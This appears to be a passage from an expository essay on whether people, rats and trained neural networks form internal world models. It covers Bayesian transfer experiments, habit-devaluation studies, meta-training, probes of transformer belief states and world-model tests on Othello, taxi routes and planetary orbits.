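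People can transfer correctly and still miss the best weight. Someone who thinks the octopus roams more widely than it does will trust the dots too much in every condition, even if they apply Bayes' rule perfectly. In *Are we really Bayesian?*, Lin, Do and colleagues (2024) therefore estimated each person's own prior and likelihood from the practised trials and used them to predict how much the person's weight should change in the new condition. They then divided the actual change by the predicted one to get a transfer score. For example, if someone's weight should fall from 0.9 to 0.7 but falls only to 0.8, the score is 0.5. A perfect score is 1, and someone who doesn't adjust at all scores 0.

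Their participants looked for a coin in a pond, using five splashes as the clue. Lin and colleagues ran each experiment twice with different people. The typical scores were:

| What was new | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| A familiar spread of splashes with a different prior, after learning the priors one at a time | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| The same, after learning both priors together | 0.46 | 0.50 |
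| A spread between two practised ones | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| A spread wider than any practised one | 0.35 | 0.40 |

People therefore transferred some of what they had learned, but usually about half as much as a Bayesian with their beliefs would. Learning both priors together made no reliable difference. Being outside the practised range seems to have mattered more, although the difference between the last two rows was statistically significant only in the larger second run. The scores are unreliable for people who rely almost entirely on the splashes, as many did in the experiment with new spreads. The researchers also excluded some participants whose scores were unrealistic.

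Someone who calculated w from its components would have no special trouble with a wide spread. Lin and colleagues suggest that people instead learn a quick mapping from what they see to an approximate posterior, which works well only in situations like those they have practised. This is the amortised inference that Gwern described. Such a mapping would explain why people adjust at once in familiar situations and only partly elsewhere.

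People may also store less than they appear to. In *Previous Motor Actions Outweigh Sensory Information in Sensorimotor Statistical Learning*, people had to combine clues from several trials to find a hidden target. A computational model in which they remembered their own earlier guesses instead of the clues fitted their behaviour best. Their experience didn't carry over to a second context that differed only slightly from the first.

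Lin and colleagues also describe the reverse test, in which the ingredients change but the best response stays the same. If the octopus roams twice as widely and the dots are also twice as scattered, w doesn't change, so someone with a list of responses can carry on as before. But someone who tracks the ingredients will see at once that the dots are more scattered, and will trust them too little until they learn that the octopus is also roaming more widely. This temporary drop in performance would be evidence of a model.

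### The complaint that Bayesian models always fit

Many studies make no such change and only look for a Bayesian model that matches people's behaviour. By the complete class theorem, some prior will fit any rule that can't be improved on, so finding a match is not surprising. Bowers and Davis argued in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012) that researchers had too much freedom to choose priors, likelihoods and utilities after seeing the data.

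One of their examples is an illusion in which objects seem to move more slowly at low contrast. Weiss and colleagues explained it by proposing that people expect slow movement and rely more on this expectation when they can't see well. They admitted having no direct evidence for such a prior. Later experiments found that fast objects can seem to move faster at low contrast. Simoncelli, who had worked on the original model with Weiss, noted with Stocker that this result would fit a prior that rises at high speeds.

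Researchers have the same freedom in choosing utilities. Goalkeepers save more penalties if they wait to see where the ball is going, but they usually jump early. Bar-Eli and colleagues suggested that jumping early is optimal for a goalkeeper who also wants to be seen trying. Bowers and Davis point out that if goalkeepers had waited, researchers could have called that optimal too, by assuming that goalkeepers wanted only to stop the ball.

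Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, replied that experiments can refute a particular Bayesian model but not the general approach, just as no single experiment could refute the germ theory of disease. Researchers can also fix a prior in advance. When Griffiths and Tenenbaum studied how people predict everyday quantities, they first collected data on how those quantities are distributed and derived the model's predictions from those data.

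Griffiths and colleagues also deny that most Bayesian modellers think the mind carries out Bayesian calculations. A model of ideal behaviour explains why a response is useful, much as aerodynamics explains the shape of a wing without describing a bird's muscles. For instance, someone can approximate Bayesian inference by remembering past events and giving more weight to those that resemble the present one, although nothing in this procedure is a prior or a likelihood. Their critics Bowers and Davis (2012), in *Is That What Bayesians Believe?*, summarise this position as treating Bayesian models as statistical tools.

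That reply defends the models but makes a good fit nearly useless for deciding what a person represents internally. Transfer tests limit the freedom Bowers and Davis object to, because the practised trials fix the prior and the likelihood before the new condition begins. Some freedom remains, since a researcher can always attribute a failure to people misjudging how scattered the new dots are.

Another way to make a fit informative is to compare the Bayesian model with a specific rival. In *Point Estimate Observers*, Schütt, Yoo and colleagues (2023) built a rival model in which the observer judges each possible answer by its single most likely explanation, rather than by adding up all its explanations. Suppose a noise in the night has one possible innocent cause, with a probability of 30%, and five possible sinister ones, each with a probability of 14%. A Bayesian observer adds up the sinister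 causes and gets a 70% chance that the noise is sinister. An observer following the rival model compares 30% with 14% and judges the noise innocent.

The rival model needs much less calculation than the Bayesian one when there are many possible explanations. In five tasks in which people sorted what they saw into categories, it predicted their choices better than the Bayesian model in two, equally well in two and much worse in one. People therefore don't seem to follow either procedure in general. But the rival also uses a prior and a likelihood, so even if it had predicted choices better in all five tasks, that would have been evidence only against the full Bayesian calculation, not against people having a model.

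### Rats and food they no longer want

Psychologists who study animals usually test for a model by changing the value of the reward. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* describes the standard experiment, in which a rat learns to press a lever for food. The researchers then make the food unattractive by letting the rat eat its fill or by pairing the food with illness. Finally, they give the rat the lever again but deliver no food, because otherwise a rat that had only learned to press could discover from the results that pressing was no longer worthwhile.

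A rat that knows which food a lever produces can use that knowledge to press less once it comes to dislike the food. A rat that has only learned to press whenever it sees the lever will continue as before. In 1982 Adams reported that the amount of training determines which happens. Rats that had earned food with 100 presses pressed less after the food lost its value, but rats that had earned it with 500 presses did not.

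This is the classic evidence that practice turns a flexible choice into a habit, and many researchers have repeated the experiment. A habit is a sensible shortcut if the food has always been worth having. The rat had no chance to practise with food it no longer wanted, so the habit saved effort but also led to a mistake that only the test revealed.

However, the effect depends on the details of training. Iguchi (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, tested three groups of 10 or 11 rats after 2, 8 or 16 days of training. Only the rats with 8 days of training pressed less for food they no longer wanted. Those with 2 days were as inflexible as those with 16, so training didn't simply replace initial knowledge of the outcome with a habit.

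In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that worked for alcohol pressed less if they had drunk some beforehand, even after at least 100 training sessions. The comparison with food isn't perfect, because a rat that has just drunk alcohol might press less for other reasons. The reward rules also differed. Iguchi's rats could earn food about once a minute however fast they pressed, but the rats in the alcohol experiment earned more by pressing more, so they kept experiencing a link between pressing and reward throughout training.

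Having a choice may help for the same reason. Kosaki and Dickinson trained one group of rats with two levers that produced different foods. Another group had one lever that produced one of the foods, and received the other food without having to press a lever. Both groups trained for a long time and ate both foods, but only the rats with two levers adjusted their behavior when one food lost its value. Knowing which lever produces which food helps a rat choose between them, but a rat with one lever can get by without knowing which food it produces, as long as it presses.

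Long practice has been much less effective at producing habits in people. Tricomi and colleagues reported in 2009 that people with three days of training kept responding for snacks they no longer wanted. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* later described five failures to produce habits in the laboratory, including attempts to repeat that result. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* reported an experiment in which pressing a key at first made a reward more likely, then made it less likely. After the change, people with three days of practice reduced their pressing as much as people with less practice.

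Some researchers have suggested that people form habits so quickly that extra training makes no difference. *The evaluation of devaluation* suggests instead that the snacks never really lost their value. Someone who is full may still be happy to win chocolate, and would then have good reason to keep pressing. An inflexible response is evidence of a shortcut only if the experimenter has checked that the payoff changed.

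Even when a rat adjusts, the test shows only that it can combine an outcome with a new value. The experiments with changed rewards and changed routes suggest that an agent could do this with a table of expected future visits, without knowing where each step leads.

### Networks that learn to act like Bayesians

Artificial networks are easier to study because researchers control their training and can read every number inside them. A network can be trained on many tasks of the same kind, a method called meta-training. In each episode, it might see some flips of a coin with a new bias and predict the next one. Its connections stay fixed within an episode, so whatever it learns about that coin has to be in its changing internal state.

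*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) compares trained networks with the best Bayesian strategy on ten prediction tasks and four gambling tasks where that strategy is known. In the gambling tasks, the network chose repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payouts, so it had to decide when to try the less familiar machine. Each episode lasted 20 steps. After training, the networks' predictions and winnings were nearly the same as those of the Bayesian strategy, although nobody had programmed them to use Bayes' rule.

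Mikulik and colleagues then compared the network's internal state with the Bayesian's. For slot machines that either pay or don't, a Bayesian needs to remember only the numbers of wins and losses on each machine. The researchers trained a small translator to turn these counts into the network's internal state, then used the translated state in place of the real one and checked whether the network still produced nearly the same output. They also translated in the other direction, from the network's state to the counts. Both translations worked well, which suggests that the network's state contains the counts in a form that the rest of the network can use.

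The check on outputs was essential because, in many of the tasks, the researchers could match the Bayesian's state about as well to the state of an *untrained* network. They suspect that even a network with random connections mixes everything it receives into its state, so a good enough translator can recover the counts although the network has never learned to use them.

The prior in such a network comes from the coins it saw in training and is built into its fixed connections. If the experimenter switched to a factory where most coins favour heads, the network would have no obvious way to replace its old prior, except by gathering more flips in each episode. It can behave like a Bayesian on every coin from the old factory and still fail the transfer test that Sato and Kording's participants passed.

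### Reading a posterior from a network

Mikulik's networks had to compress the past into a state of limited size. A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, can look back at its whole input each time it makes a prediction. Like any agent with plenty of storage, it doesn't need to keep a posterior.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for posteriors in small transformers trained only to predict the next symbol in a sequence. One of the simplest processes they describe produces a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, over and over. An observer who knows this but joins at an unknown point has to work out where in the cycle the process is.

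If the first two digits are 0 and 1, the next digit must be a random one, and the one after it is certain to be 0. If the first two digits are 1 and 0, the process is equally likely to be at the start of a cycle or at the 1, so the next digit is again equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the one after it has only a 25% chance of being 0. The two posteriors therefore give the same prediction for the next digit but different predictions for the one after.

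Shai and colleagues tested whether a transformer distinguishes such cases by recording its activations, the numbers it passes from one layer to the next, and fitting a probe to them. The probe could only multiply each number by a fixed weight and add up the results, so it couldn't do much of the inference itself.

In their first experiment, the process had three hidden states, so each posterior is a point in a triangle. The possible posteriors form a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The probe recovered this pattern from the 64 activations in the transformer's last layer. It worked almost as well on new inputs when the researchers fitted it to only 20% of the data. When they shuffled the posteriors among the inputs, the recovered pattern collapsed to a point, so the probe could not reproduce the pattern regardless of how activations and posteriors were paired. The pattern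 emerged gradually as the transformer learned.

In that process, however, different posteriors also lead to different predictions for the next symbol, so a network that predicts accurately would show much of the same pattern anyway. The second experiment avoids this problem by using a process with 36 possible posteriors, many of which give the same next prediction. The distances between the transformer's internal states matched the distances between posteriors closely (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched the distances between next predictions poorly (R² = 0.31). The transformer kept distinctions that it didn't need for the next symbol but would need later.

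The probe recovered these distinctions only from all the layers together. The last layer, which the transformer uses directly for its next prediction, had lost some of them, as one would expect if a state keeps only what a later choice requires.

In 2025 Piotrowski and colleagues studied how transformers produce these patterns. A Bayesian updates after each symbol, but a transformer processes all the symbols in parallel. The team found that the first layer makes a partial update, limited by what parallel processing allows, and that later layers refine it. A transformer can therefore approximate the posterior without the standard symbol-by-symbol updating.

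### From presence to causal role

A probe shows that information is present, but the network may not use it. To test this, researchers change the internal state and check whether the output changes to match. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Its training data included neither the board nor the rules, but a probe could read from its activations which pieces were on which squares. The researchers then altered the activations so that the probe's reading of one square changed to a different piece. The transformer's predictions changed to moves that would be legal on the altered board, even for some boards that can't occur in a real game.

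This kind of experiment shows that the representation helps cause the behaviour, but not that it covers everything or that the network can use it for another purpose. In a test of transfer, Sato and Kording's participants must have put their knowledge to a new use when they adjusted to a new combination, but the result doesn't show where or in what form they stored it. Recovering transition probabilities from an agent's choices doesn't show this either.

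### Good directions from a bad map

A network can pass a probe and still fail when conditions change. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The transformers learned to give directions between two places, and nearly all the turns they suggested were possible. A probe of their activations could usually identify which intersection a journey had reached.

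Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the transformers treated intersections consistently. Two routes to the same intersection, with the same destination, should allow the same continuations, while routes to different intersections should allow at least some different ones. This test resembles the strict definition of a model, but it applies to what the transformers would do next instead of to their memory. The transformers often failed. When the researchers reconstructed a street map from the directions, it contained streets that don't exist, some of which crossed over others like flyovers.

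The faults had little effect on ordinary journeys, but they mattered when a journey went off course. The researchers sometimes forced a transformer to take a legal turn it hadn't chosen. When they did this at only 1% of turns to one trained on the shortest routes, the share of successful journeys fell from nearly all to about two-thirds. Someone with a reliable map would find a new route from wherever they were.

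In 2025 Vafa and another group of colleagues applied the same idea to planets. They trained a transformer on orbits from simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict the planets' next positions very accurately. They then trained it further, on a small number of examples, to predict the force on each planet. If the transformer had learned Newtonian mechanics, this should have been easy. But its predictions were poor, and the formulas the researchers fitted to them were strange and differed from one set of solar systems to another.

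It isn't clear that a network should learn about force from orbits alone. If a planet on a circular orbit moved 10 degrees in the last interval, it will move 10 degrees in the next, and a network can predict this without any model of gravity. For an elongated orbit, it can fit an ellipse to the past positions. This shortcut works as long as the sun's mass stays the same. If the mass suddenly doubled, the planet would leave its old ellipse, and a network that only continued ellipses would predict the wrong positions. The result therefore shows that the network lacked a general model, which the training task hadn't required.

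A 2026 reply from Ziming Liu and colleagues supports this reading. They changed how a transformer represented positions and added noise to its training, and it learned to fit ellipses well. When they also limited it to the most recent positions, it developed an internal representation of force. It could no longer rely on fitting a curve to a long record, so it had to work out how the planet was accelerating. What a network learns about the world can therefore depend on how much of the past it can access.

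### Whether variety produces models

The theorems about rich sets of tasks suggest that agents that have to handle more varied situations should have better models. The taxi experiments fit this: the transformers that Vafa and colleagues trained on random walks through the city handled detours much better than those trained on shortest routes. A shortest route rarely includes a side street that leads away from the destination, so training only on such routes provides little information about where that street goes. Similarly, Othello transformers trained on random legal games were more consistent about the board than those trained on games between champions, who avoid most legal moves.

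Neither comparison isolates the effect of variety, because the random walks and random games also provided far more training data. Kosaki and Dickinson's rat experiment controls better for the amount of training, since both groups trained for a long time and received similar amounts of each food.

In 2023 Raventós and colleagues trained transformers on different numbers of tasks. Each task was a numerical relationship between inputs and outputs, and the transformer had to predict the output for a new input after seeing a few examples. Transformers trained on few tasks behaved like a Bayesian who believes that no other relationships exist. They did well on those tasks and badly on new ones. Once the number of tasks passed a threshold, roughly between 16,000 and 33,000 in the main setting, the transformers behaved like a Bayesian who considers every relationship possible, and could handle ones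 they had never seen.

Both kinds of transformer made nearly Bayesian predictions on the tasks they were trained on, so only tests on new relationships could tell them apart. The threshold may exist because a network's storage is limited. A few hundred relationships are easy to memorise, but with tens of thousands, a general rule may take less storage than a table of answers.
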